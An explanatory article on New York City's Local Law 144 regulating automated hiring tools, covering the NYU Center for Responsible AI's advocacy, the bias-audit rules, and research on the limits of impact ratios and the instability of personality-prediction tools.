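# The NYU Center for Responsible AI and New York City's Local Law 144 on Hiring Algorithms

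## What does Local Law 144 require, and how did the NYU center become involved?

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to sort job applicants and choose employees for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

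The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI (R/AI) at New York University, took part in the deliberations over the bill and later commented on DCWP's draft rules. She supported the law but argued that its audit requirements are too weak.

### Who and what the law covers

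The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that build the tools. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as software that relies on artificial intelligence, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling and produces a "simplified output" such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The software counts as an AEDT only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The definition excludes spreadsheets, calculators, databases and junk email filters.

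DCWP explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, that the law covers screening at any point in hiring or promotion, even if the tool doesn't make the final choice. The job must be based at an office in the city, at least part time, or be fully remote and associated with a city office. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

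The law covers only candidates who have applied for a specific position, so software that scans a résumé bank or picks people to invite to apply needs no audit. This leaves out the earliest stage of hiring, where researchers have also found disparities. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (Stoyanovich, 2020) cites a 2015 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with invented web users who differed only in stated gender. Google showed ads for a career coaching service for high-paying executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

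The phrase "substantially assist or replace" decides most cases, and the statute does not define it. DCWP's final rule limits it to three situations:

- the employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factor;
- the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

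If an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight in a decision, and an interview and references 30% each, it needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the employer instead weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the other two, the same software is no longer an AEDT. *Null Compliance* concludes that two employers can run identical models and have different duties because they describe their own procedures differently.

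DCWP widened another part of the definition in its last revision. An earlier draft covered only techniques whose inputs and parameters are refined through cross-validation or training and testing data, which are standard ways of checking a model against data held back from it. The law firm Proskauer noted that the final rule dropped this condition but kept the narrow reading of "substantially assist or replace". More kinds of software can therefore qualify as AEDTs, but only where an employer gives their output decisive weight.

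### The bias audit

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. An early draft defined independence more loosely. Mike Fetzer, who commented on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), pointed out that the draft's examples had a vendor and an employer carrying out the audit themselves, and DCWP tightened the definition in the next version. The agency does not approve or list auditors.

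A vendor may commission an audit and offer it to many customers, but each employer remains responsible. An employer may rely on such an audit only if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or has never used the tool before.

Audits normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. DCWP has set no threshold for statistical significance and no standard for test data. It forbids auditors from using software to guess candidates' race or sex when the employer has not collected that information.

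The calculations themselves are short. For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor computes a selection rate for each group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and computes a scoring rate:

*Selection rate = people in the group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied*

*Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the overall median ÷ people in the group*

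*Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate*

Suppose that 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and that 300 men and 180 women advance.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 180 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

In the example, women advance at three quarters of the rate of men, a ratio of 0.75. Lawyers and regulators in the United States often compare such ratios with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests a disparate impact and warrants a closer look. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Twelve more women would have had to advance for the ratio to reach 0.80.

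Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, such as four fifths, that a tool must meet. DCWP states in its answers that the law requires no action after a bad result, so the employer in the example could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but other bodies enforce them. DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

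The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, with the same categories employers use to report their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The calculation does not cover age or disability.

Groups that combine sex with race or ethnicity can be very small. In one sample audit in the final rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82. Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, the lowest in the sample, but there are only 12 of them, and three scored above the median. Two groups share the highest scoring rate, and one of them has four members. An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must then publish the group's size and rate and justify the exclusion. The four-member group makes up 2.4% of the applicants,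 so it would have to stay in.

### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date and a summary of results on the employment section of its website, or link to them there. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the impact ratios. It also gives the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must add the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this online for at least six months after the last use.

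The employer must notify candidates and employees who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and the notice must name the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. It can give this notice by email, in the job posting or through a general notice on its careers page that need not mention a particular position. The employer must also disclose what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request.

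The statute requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", and NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich comments on NYC bill to rein in AI hiring tools* described the bill as giving candidates the option of another process, such as review by a human. Under the final rule, however, the employer must explain how to make the request but does not have to provide an alternative process. Any duty to accommodate a candidate, for instance because of a disability, would have to come from other laws. Fetzer asked in October 2022 why an employer should have to explain how to request something it need not provide. DCWP kept both provisions and added the words "if available".

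The civil penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional violation on the same day. Each later violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a required notice. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days) and notes that the statute is unclear about whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. In practice, the city depends on complaints to find violations.

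### From the sale of tools to their use

The law began as a different kind of bill, Int 1894, which regulated the sale of hiring tools. Laurie Cumbo, the Council's majority leader, sponsored it, and the Council introduced it on February 27, 2020, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) that a developer selling a tool in the city would have had to show a bias audit from the past year and offer the buyer a new one annually at no extra cost. The audit would have covered every characteristic that the city's anti-discrimination law protects, including age, disability and sexual orientation. Employers would have had to notify candidates within 30 days of using the tool.

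By the time of the vote, the bill regulated the use of hiring algorithms. Employers had to make sure the tools were audited and tell candidates about them beforehand, so that candidates could decide whether to apply. The bill also narrowed the required audit to sex, race and ethnicity. One reason to regulate employers is that a city has power over those within its limits but little over software companies based elsewhere. The drawback, as *Null Compliance* notes, is that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data and the inner workings of the model. Anway reported in an early analysis of the law that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that changes before passage had significantly diluted the bill.

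The Council passed the bill on November 10, 2021, by 38 votes to 4. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law and was set to take effect on January 1, 2023.

Rulemaking continued past that date. DCWP published a first draft of the rules on September 23, 2022 and held a hearing on November 4. A second draft followed on December 23, with a hearing on January 23, 2023. Meanwhile, the city postponed enforcement to April 15, according to Hogan Lovells' survey of AI rules, *United States of America*. The city published the final rule on April 6 and postponed enforcement again, to July 5, 2023, according to National Law Review's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* (2023).

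### The task force, the center and the library workshops

Stoyanovich had worked on the city's algorithms before the bill or the center existed. Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force on the automated decision systems that city agencies use, and de Blasio appointed her to it. It was the first such body in the United States. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* (2026) credits her with helping to lay the groundwork for responsible AI governance in the city.

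Her own account at the time was bleaker. On April 4, 2019, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, reported that the city had not identified a single system to the task force, despite numerous requests. (Barocas, a fellow member, was a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell University.) Officials did not suggest until the day before the hearing that two examples might follow, and they gave no date. The city cited privacy and security, but the two members replied that nobody could weigh those concerns without basic facts about real systems.

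Stoyanovich and Barocas also said that the task force had been developing "ADS Cards", forms on which the developers and operators of a system would give specific details about it. The city had the members abandon the cards, for reasons the two called unclear. They asked the Council to press the city for information, and to give the task force legal authority to demand it if the city refused. They also wanted closer oversight by the Council and, if needed, more time for the work.

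Stoyanovich became founding director of R/AI in 2020, together with Steven Kuyan. The center does research, trains students and practitioners, and advises on policy. The *Center for Responsible AI Brochure* describes the center's aim as a future in which society accepts only AI systems that are trustworthy, safe and effective. In December 2020, the center told the Council that the task force had made little progress toward concrete recommendations, and that the bill, Int 1894, was an opportunity to act in one domain, hiring.

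That argument appears in the NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Public Engagement Showreel*, which mainly reports on the center's public events in autumn 2020. The center ran three one-hour online workshops with the Queens Public Library, on September 22 and 25 and November 17. Nearly 100 people attended, including new jobseekers, older professionals and freelancers. The organizers compared algorithms to a sourdough recipe and disclosure to the nutrition label on food. They also gave résumé advice, described the bill and asked for opinions on its audits and notices. A public forum with the local publisher Schneps Media drew another 140 people live, and the center counted more than 300 participants across all its events in ten weeks.

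People at the library sessions wanted to know how to use the systems to their advantage, and worried about bias and about not knowing when an employer was using one. In questions the center printed from its events, one participant asked how to find out whether an employer or a job advertisement uses AI, another asked how to minimize bias when applying "as a racial minority", and a third did not feel free to withhold personal data. The law's notice requirement later addressed the first question, at least for city residents whose employers regard their software as an AEDT. However, participants chose to attend the sessions, which were not a survey, and the center was arguing for regulation when it summarized their comments.

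The center also recruited experts to testify when the Council's technology committee heard the bill on November 13, 2020. CDIA, a consumer data trade association that opposed the bill, acknowledged that supporting witnesses substantially outnumbered opponents. In a letter published by BetaNYC (2020), eleven organizations, including civil rights groups and the AI Now Institute (another research group then at NYU), declined to support the bill as drafted. They feared that companies could satisfy it with a perfunctory internal audit, and objected that it set no penalty for selling or using a tool found to be biased.

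Stoyanovich shared part of that worry but still backed the bill. In written testimony dated the day before the hearing, she offered "strong support" and warned that much more work was needed for the audits and disclosures to be "more than a rubber stamp".

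## What did Stoyanovich and the center ask for, and what did the city adopt?

Stoyanovich submitted testimony on the law to the City Council in November 2020, when it was still a bill, and to DCWP in June 2022, November 2022 and January 2023, as the agency worked on the rules. Each time she asked for audits that cover more than disparate impact and check whether a tool works, and for explanations that job seekers can use. DCWP adopted little of this. The final rule sets out how to calculate impact ratios, but it does not require an auditor to look for age or disability bias or to check whether a tool's scores predict anything.

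### The requests of 2020

In her first testimony, Stoyanovich recommended that audits cover more than disparate impact, report on a tool's effectiveness and follow uniform, public criteria. She also recommended that employers tell job seekers which qualifications and characteristics a tool had screened for, in a form they could understand and act on. Finally, she asked the city to spend money on teaching the public about data and algorithms.

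Stoyanovich said it was dangerous to trust, without evidence, vendors' frequent claim that software was the only alternative to biased people. She argued that hiring software is an engineering product, and that nobody would build a bridge without being sure it was safe and worked as specified. In her view, an audit should therefore establish whether a tool finds promising candidates better than a coin flip, how the vendor tested it, and whether the people in the test resembled New York's applicants.

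She also wanted audits to explain why each feature, or piece of information a model uses, is relevant to the job. A model can find a statistical link between a feature and success at work that no one can explain, and the link may come from chance or past bias. Some software claims to predict performance from body language and speech in interview videos, a premise she called "at best an elaborate random number generator". Even a relevant feature can carry different information for different groups. For example, scores on the math section of the SAT, a college admissions test, differ by race in both average and distribution.

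In March 2021, Stoyanovich, Alexandra Reeve Givens and the journalist Hilke Schellmann argued for regulation in a New York Times article about racism and sexism. Stoyanovich later told DCWP that age was the most prominent topic in readers' comments, and argued that tools should therefore be tested for age bias. The comments are evidence of public concern, but they don't measure how often hiring tools reject older people.

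### How her priorities changed

In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich*, Stoyanovich (2023) submitted her last statement to DCWP together with the two from 2022. The June 2022 statement kept the three recommendations from 2020 and added evidence from her team that two personality prediction tools gave unstable results.

In November 2022 Stoyanovich began her recommendations with a new one, that job seekers, employees and their representatives should help set the standards for audits and notices. She said that vendors, employers and companies hoping to sell audits had dominated the discussion, although the law exists to protect candidates and employees. She had no commercial interest in hiring tools, but did not think she alone could speak for job seekers, and she offered the center's help in bringing them together. She no longer listed public education as a separate recommendation.

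By January 2023, Stoyanovich's first recommendation concerned the notice to candidates. She said DCWP had concentrated almost entirely on the bias audit, which was "by far not the only or, in my opinion, the most important" part of the law. She expected a good notice to help show whether a tool's predictions were valid, and to give candidates grounds to contest a decision. She had already said, after the Council passed the bill in 2021, that its disclosure requirements were the best part, according to NYU Tandon. But a notice can reveal only that a tool screens for an irrelevant trait, not whether it measures a relevant one accurately. Testing whether tools work was now her second recommendation, up from third in November.

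The record partly supports her complaint about commercial influence. Ten people testified at the January 23 hearing, according to the transcript (DCWP, 2023). Four represented companies that sell hiring software or audits: ADP, HireVue, Pymetrics and BABL AI. The others included Stoyanovich, a council member and the head of the Freelancers Union, which represents independent workers. Commercial speakers were a minority, but nobody testified simply as a job seeker.

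### The posting label and the decision label

Stoyanovich proposed a pair of labels for the notices, modeled on food nutrition labels. She described them in a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, which NYU Tandon's *Hiring and AI* summarizes, and brought them to DCWP in June 2022.

Job seekers would see the posting label before applying. It would briefly describe the screening process and list the criteria, so that they could give informed consent, opt out of part of the process or request an accommodation. For instance, a deaf applicant who learned that software would analyze speech in a video interview could ask for a different format.

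Rejected applicants would receive the decision label. It would show how their qualifications compared with the job's requirements and with other applicants' qualifications, and how the software had extracted the information. An applicant turned down for lacking a license might discover that the software had missed the license listed on their résumé, and ask for a correction. If the software was right, the applicant would know what to do before applying again. Stoyanovich gave the example of taking a certification exam.

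Stoyanovich wanted the labels to follow a standard, so that people could compare their standing across employers and vendors, and she wanted job seekers to help design and test them. Managers often don't know what data their screening software uses, and the labels would also let them see the factors and decide whether to change them. The decision label would be the harder of the two to produce, because a complex model's rejection of someone may not have a simple explanation.

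### A label for recruiters

The center also worked on a label for people who use hiring software. Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems*, proposed one for LinkedIn Recruiter, which recruiters use to search for candidates. Mona Sloane, a researcher at the center, led the study, and Stoyanovich was a coauthor. They argued that perfect transparency for everyone is impossible, and that designers should instead work out what a particular profession needs to know, an approach they called "contextual transparency".

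NYU Tandon's *Better transparency* describes how researchers design the label. They first use interviews or surveys to find out who uses a system, how they use it and what they need to know. They then study the system's inputs, outputs and technical limits. Finally, they design the label to help achieve a specific outcome, such as a more diverse pool of candidates.

Recruiters search LinkedIn with keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT, and receive a ranked list. The researchers found that recruiters typically checked the results instead of trusting the ranking blindly, and often went back to adjust the keywords. Recruiters also said that not knowing how the system worked made it harder to recruit for diversity.

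The proposed label has "passive" factors, which describe how the system works in general, and "active" factors, which relate to the particular search and change with it. The label would appear in the recruiter's normal workflow, so that the recruiter could judge whether the ranking matched the purpose of the search and then refine it. To find out whether the label helps, the researchers suggested interviews, diaries kept by recruiters and, if possible, A/B tests, which compare users who see a label with users who don't.

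NYU Tandon presents contextual transparency as an approach that could serve Local Law 144. The connection is loose in this case because the law's notices go to candidates, whereas this label is for recruiters. The law also does not cover recruiters' searches for people who have not yet applied.

### Her requests and the final rule

The table compares Stoyanovich's requests with DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

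| Request | Final rule |
|---|---|
| Test for age bias | Not required |
| Test for disability bias | Not required |
| Test for bias against intersectional groups | Required for sex combined with race or ethnicity |
| Check whether the tool works | Not required |
| Explain why the features are relevant to the job | Not required |
| Use uniform public criteria | Partly adopted: common formulas and published figures, but few standards for data |
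| Give a specific, usable notice before screening | Partly adopted: the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics, but in no set format or detail |
| Explain a rejection afterwards | Not required |
| Give job seekers a part in setting standards | Public comments and hearings, but no continuing role |

The statute says the audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. DCWP presented its calculations as a minimum, so an auditor may add tests for age bias or effectiveness, but an employer can comply without them.

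One of Stoyanovich's objections does not match the draft she was commenting on. In January 2023 she wrote that "intersectional discrimination is not considered in scope". But DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), published a month earlier, required separate impact ratios for groups that combine sex with race or ethnicity, and the final rule kept this requirement. Her statement would be accurate for combinations that involve age or disability, such as older women, but she did not limit it to those.

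A sample audit in the final rule shows what the requirement adds. A résumé screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.979 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial or ethnic group, but the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789, just under four fifths. The tool selects seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to about 0.90. The group makes up less than 1% of the 2,571 applicants in the calculation, so the auditor could leave out its ratio under the 2% exclusion.

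Disability is harder to audit than sex or race because employers often lack the data. Stoyanovich acknowledged in 2020 that people with disabilities often do not report them. In *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), Raghavan, then a researcher at Cornell University, said that an auditor cannot measure disparities in attributes that vendors do not record, such as disability or sexual orientation. Collecting this information is not necessarily desirable either, since applicants may not want to give it.

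Some groups proposed examining the tool itself instead of comparing selection rates. Schwarz (2023), in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), asked DCWP to make employers state whether any disability might affect a tool's output. The research institute Data & Society (2023) wanted auditors to choose their tests based on the information a tool uses. It cited an experiment by journalists in which a personality profiling tool gave significantly different results when candidates wore glasses or a headscarf, or sat in front of a bookshelf. An auditor could find such effects without knowing any real applicant's disability or religion. The institute said audits should treat the federal sex and race categories as a minimum.

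Raghavan's testimony shows why bias and validity are hard to separate. He asked the Council to require tests for "differential validity", a gap between groups in how accurately a tool identifies strong candidates. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply, that 20 in each group would do the job well, and that a tool advances 20 from each. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if 16 of the 20 white applicants it advances are strong and only eight of the 20 Black applicants are, the tool has rejected four strong white applicants and 12 strong Black ones. Raghavan supported the bill as a step in the right direction but warned that no audit can certify a tool as free of bias. The final rule does not require the test he proposed.

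The common formulas partly meet Stoyanovich's call for uniform criteria, since anyone can compare two published ratios. But the audits behind those ratios may not be comparable, because DCWP let auditors decide how much data is enough and what test data to use. The NYCLU also asked DCWP to stop employers from using a tool in a materially different way from the one the auditor tested. A tool may show no disparate impact with one cutoff score and a clear disparity with another.

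The notices fall furthest short of what she proposed. DCWP's rule sets out in detail when and how employers must deliver them, but does not define the "job qualifications and characteristics" they must contain. It has no equivalent of the decision label. Rejected applicants can ask what type of data the tool collected and where it came from, but the rule gives them no right to learn how the tool evaluated them.

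### Who else tried to shape the rules

The fiercest dispute was over which tools the law covers, a question Stoyanovich's recommendations did not address. DCWP's first draft counted a tool as an AEDT if the employer used its output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The second draft narrowed the definition by removing "or modify". Civil liberties and research groups warned that this would exempt most software, because human recruiters usually make the final choice. Data & Society asked how DCWP would verify the weight an employer gives to a score. The NYCLU pointed out that an employer could avoid auditing two automated tools by weighting them equally.

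Some companies agreed with them. Frida Polli, the founder of the assessment vendor Pymetrics, said in a statement read at the hearing that the draft would exempt many if not most hiring technologies. BABL AI, which sells audits, said employers extremely rarely deployed tools in the ways the definition described. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, most obviously BABL AI, since a broader law would bring auditors more work. Their position complicates Stoyanovich's account that commercial interests dominated the process, because not all the companies wanted a weaker law.

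Business groups wanted looser rules. In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to cover only tools whose output is the sole factor in a decision. It also wanted employers to publish "a statement on adverse impact" instead of the selection rates and impact ratios, and to have at least 12 months to adjust. The Chamber objected to the intersectional calculations because applicants report sex and race separately. That objection is weak where an employer has both answers for the same person and can combine them, but stronger where it has collected neither. Both the Chamber and ADP, a payroll and human resources company, wanted to let employers use auditors from their own staff. ADP argued that insiders often understand a system best.

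HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, objected to the ten business days' notice because some employers now hire within days or hours. NYU Langone Health, the university's medical center, objected too. On DCWP's rulemaking page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and said that delays would prolong staff shortages. DCWP kept the ten days but allowed employers to post a general notice on their websites. DCWP explains that once the notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for any position, regardless of when it posts the job. This largely removes the delay, but it also lets employers avoid giving candidates the job-specific information that Stoyanovich thought they needed.

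DCWP gave neither side all it wanted. It kept the narrow reading of "substantially assist or replace", but it also kept the requirements for outside auditors and published figures. Enforcement began about three months after the final rule, half the time ADP had requested. Several late changes match specific comments. HireVue warned that vendors could escape the law by skipping cross-validation, and DCWP dropped the cross-validation condition. BABL AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for applicant numbers in the results for scoring tools, and DCWP added them. The NYCLU noted that the draft had no cutoff for very small groups, and DCWP introduced the 2% exclusion in the final version. The agency was more willing to fix its formulas and definitions than to widen the purpose of the audit, and none of the changes it listed in April 2023 corresponds to Stoyanovich's four recommendations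 from January.

### Her verdict

Stoyanovich had expected weak audits from the start. In 2021 she described the requirements as "rudimentary" and "very easy to meet". After DCWP issued the final rule, NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools* reported her concern that the lack of rigor could lead to "fairwashing", in which an audit gives a stamp of approval to "nonsensical" software that does little better than choosing at random.

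Stoyanovich still seems to have preferred a weak law to none. She backed the bill in 2020 while warning about its audits, and in January 2023 she praised DCWP's efforts and called the law "an incredible opportunity" for the city. The Center for Democracy and Technology was more pessimistic and told DCWP that the law's audit and notice requirements would not ensure accountability. The fairwashing argument can support that pessimism, since an employer may trust a useless tool more once it has passed an audit. Stoyanovich's case for the law therefore rests heavily on disclosure, which she had said would "shine a light on the features that these tools are using", but the final rule left employers much discretion over disclosure.

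## Can the required audit show that a hiring tool is fair, or that it works?

Stoyanovich asked in 2020 whether a hiring tool could find promising candidates better than a coin flip. The audit that Local Law 144 requires cannot answer her question, because the auditor does not compare the tool's choices with job performance. The audit can detect one kind of unfairness, a gap between groups in how often the tool favors them. But the size of the gap can change with the cutoff score, and the gap alone does not show whether the tool is at fault.

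### A tool that chooses at random

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and a fifth of each group would do it well. The employer's software ignores the applications and gives each person a 30% chance of advancing. On average it advances 300 men and 240 women, for an impact ratio of 1.00. In a single run it might advance 290 men and 248 women. The rates would then be 29% and 31%, and the ratio for men would be 0.94, well above four fifths.

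The software cannot predict which applicants are strong candidates. On average, it advances 540 people, of whom 108 (20%) are strong candidates, the same share as among all applicants. It turns away the other 252 strong candidates, yet the employer could still publish an audit with excellent results.

A tool that scores people at random can also look biased when a group is small. In a group of 12, six people will score above the median on average, but about 7% of the time three or fewer will. In DCWP's sample audit of a "culture fit" tool, three of 12 Asian women scored above the median. The 2% exclusion lets auditors avoid some of these flukes, but leaves the excluded groups unchecked. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to abolish the exclusion because several groups, including Native Americans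 and Pacific Islanders, make up less than 2% of New York's population. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits.

An accurate tool can have a poor ratio. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a license, which 40 of the men and 24 of the women hold. Software that identifies the license holders perfectly will advance 40% of the men and 24% of the women, a ratio of 0.60. Under federal employment law, an employer whose practice shows a disparate impact can defend it by proving that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. An employer using the random tool would never have to prove this, because the tool shows no disparity.

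Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand that the city chose the impact ratio because an auditor can calculate it without "true labels", meaning records of which applicants were qualified. But without such records, an auditor cannot tell from equal ratios whether a model evaluates qualifications accurately.

### The center's audit of two personality tests

A hiring test has to measure what it claims to, and what it measures has to matter for the job. *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, an article on auditing hiring algorithms, recommends tracing how a tool's makers turned an idea such as skill or personality into a score. Some tools don't measure what they claim to. One automated phone interview gave high scores for "English competency" to a candidate who was speaking German or Chinese, according to Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected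 Influences on AI Personality Prediction*.

Rhea and colleagues, an NYU team that included Stoyanovich, Sloane and Schellmann, audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality. They tested stability, or whether a product gives nearly the same scores when its input changes in ways that should not matter. They did not try to settle whether personality predicts success at work, which psychologists have disputed for decades.

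A tool must be stable to be valid. If a bathroom scale shows 60 kilograms and then 80 for the same person a minute later, at least one reading is wrong. But a stable tool is not necessarily valid. A tool that scored applicants by the length of their surnames would be stable, but its scores would be useless for hiring.

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students at NYU, of whom 89 submitted résumés, 92 gave LinkedIn addresses and 32 gave Twitter accounts. Between November 2020 and September 2021 they ran this material through both products, using ordinary paid subscriptions. Both products score dominance, steadiness and the other traits in DiSC, a personality model popular with businesses. Humantic AI also scores extraversion and the rest of the "Big Five" traits, which academic psychologists favor.

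For each test, the researchers changed one feature of the input and kept the rest as constant as they could. They ranked the participants on each trait under both versions and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. They also checked whether one version gave generally higher scores, and how much the scores changed in total.

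The team took its thresholds from a standard text on psychological measurement, in which a correlation of 0.80 is acceptable for comparing groups, but 0.90 is the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 is desirable. A product failed a test if the correlation for any trait fell below 0.90 or if the trait's scores shifted significantly in one direction. The table combines the team's summary of results with correlations from the journal version of the study, *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*.

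| Change | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Different résumé file format | Failed (0.82 to 0.92) | Passed (0.98 to 1.00) |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | Failed (0.08 to 0.69) |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | Failed (0.23 to 0.53) | Failed (0.18 to 0.71) |
| Same input, scored again immediately | Passed | Passed |
| Same input, scored again after 31 days | Passed | Failed |
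| Same person's LinkedIn profile at a later date | Failed | Failed |
| Same person's Twitter account at a later date | Not applicable | Passed |

The file format test compared Crystal's scores for a PDF résumé with its scores for the same résumé as raw text. The correlation was 0.82 for dominance and 0.83 for influence, both below the minimum. Two participants' steadiness scores rose from around 30 to around 60 when Crystal read the PDF instead of the text, and two others' scores fell by about as much.

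Changes like these could leave an impact ratio the same. Crystal's median score for each trait hardly changed from one run to the next, because some people gained about as much as others lost. An auditor who compares only group totals will not notice that individuals have moved up or down.

Both products did much worse when the researchers replaced the résumé with the same person's LinkedIn profile. Crystal's correlation for dominance was 0.23. Humantic AI's correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.71, but these probably overstate its stability, because 57 of the 84 résumés contained some form of LinkedIn address, and the researchers had found that Humantic AI took information from LinkedIn when a résumé included one. Among the other 27 participants, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

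The researchers traced this behavior using their own accounts. When Humantic AI processed a document containing an email address and a LinkedIn address, it permanently linked the two. Submitting a page with only the email address then produced the full LinkedIn personality profile. A job seeker could therefore submit a new résumé and receive a score that did not reflect it. In one case, the product linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

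Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could be considered a valid testing instrument. That conclusion follows if an employer treats the different inputs as interchangeable, as the vendors allowed. But the scores might still be meaningful if an employer used one kind of input, such as a PDF résumé, for every applicant. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not test this.

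The sample was also narrow, consisting of graduate students in data science, engineering and mathematics at one university. They may resemble each other more than ordinary applicants do, which tends to lower correlations between rankings. This might matter for a correlation of 0.82, but it is a poor explanation for one near zero. Some of the comparisons for Humantic AI used scores produced about four months apart, so changes to the product may account for part of the difference. Humantic AI also discovered the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent. They had no reason to think the company altered its product in response, but they could not rule it out.

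The results cover two products as they were in 2020 and 2021. The team chose them partly because they take easily altered text as input and return numerical scores, so the failures are weak evidence of how common instability is among hiring tools.

### Equal at the median, unequal at the cutoff

The law has another weakness for tools that give scores. The scoring rate uses the overall median as its cutoff, as if the employer advanced half of all applicants. Many employers advance far fewer. NYU Langone's figures, for example, work out to about 29 applications per position.

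Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, which also sells audits, showed in *Local Law 144* that two groups can have the same median score but differ sharply elsewhere. In their simplest example, both groups' scores form a bell curve around 50, but one group's are more spread out. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 8 points in group A and 12 in group B.

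| Cutoff score | Group A above cutoff | Group B above cutoff | Impact ratio of the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 894 | 798 | 0.89 |
| 50 (the median) | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 65 | 30 | 106 | 0.28 |

The published audit would show a ratio of 1.00 for both groups. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, group A's interview rate is little more than a quarter of group B's. With a cutoff of 40, group B is slightly worse off.

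Filippi and colleagues then looked for the problem in real data. A recruitment company gave them scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates, along with the cutoff it actually used, 50 points out of 100. For each model, they checked whether the median and the cutoff gave the same result under the four-fifths rule, once for sex and once for ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, the results differed for at least one group. In three of these four, a disparity appeared at the cutoff but not at the median. For example, multiracial candidates had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff with one model. In the fourth, a disparity against Asian candidates appeared only at the median.

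The two methods therefore agreed in 16 of 20 comparisons, and one of the four disagreements was tiny (0.80 against 0.79). This is weaker support than the theoretical example might suggest. But this company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where a cutoff is likely to resemble the median. The data cannot show how often a more selective employer would get a misleading result.

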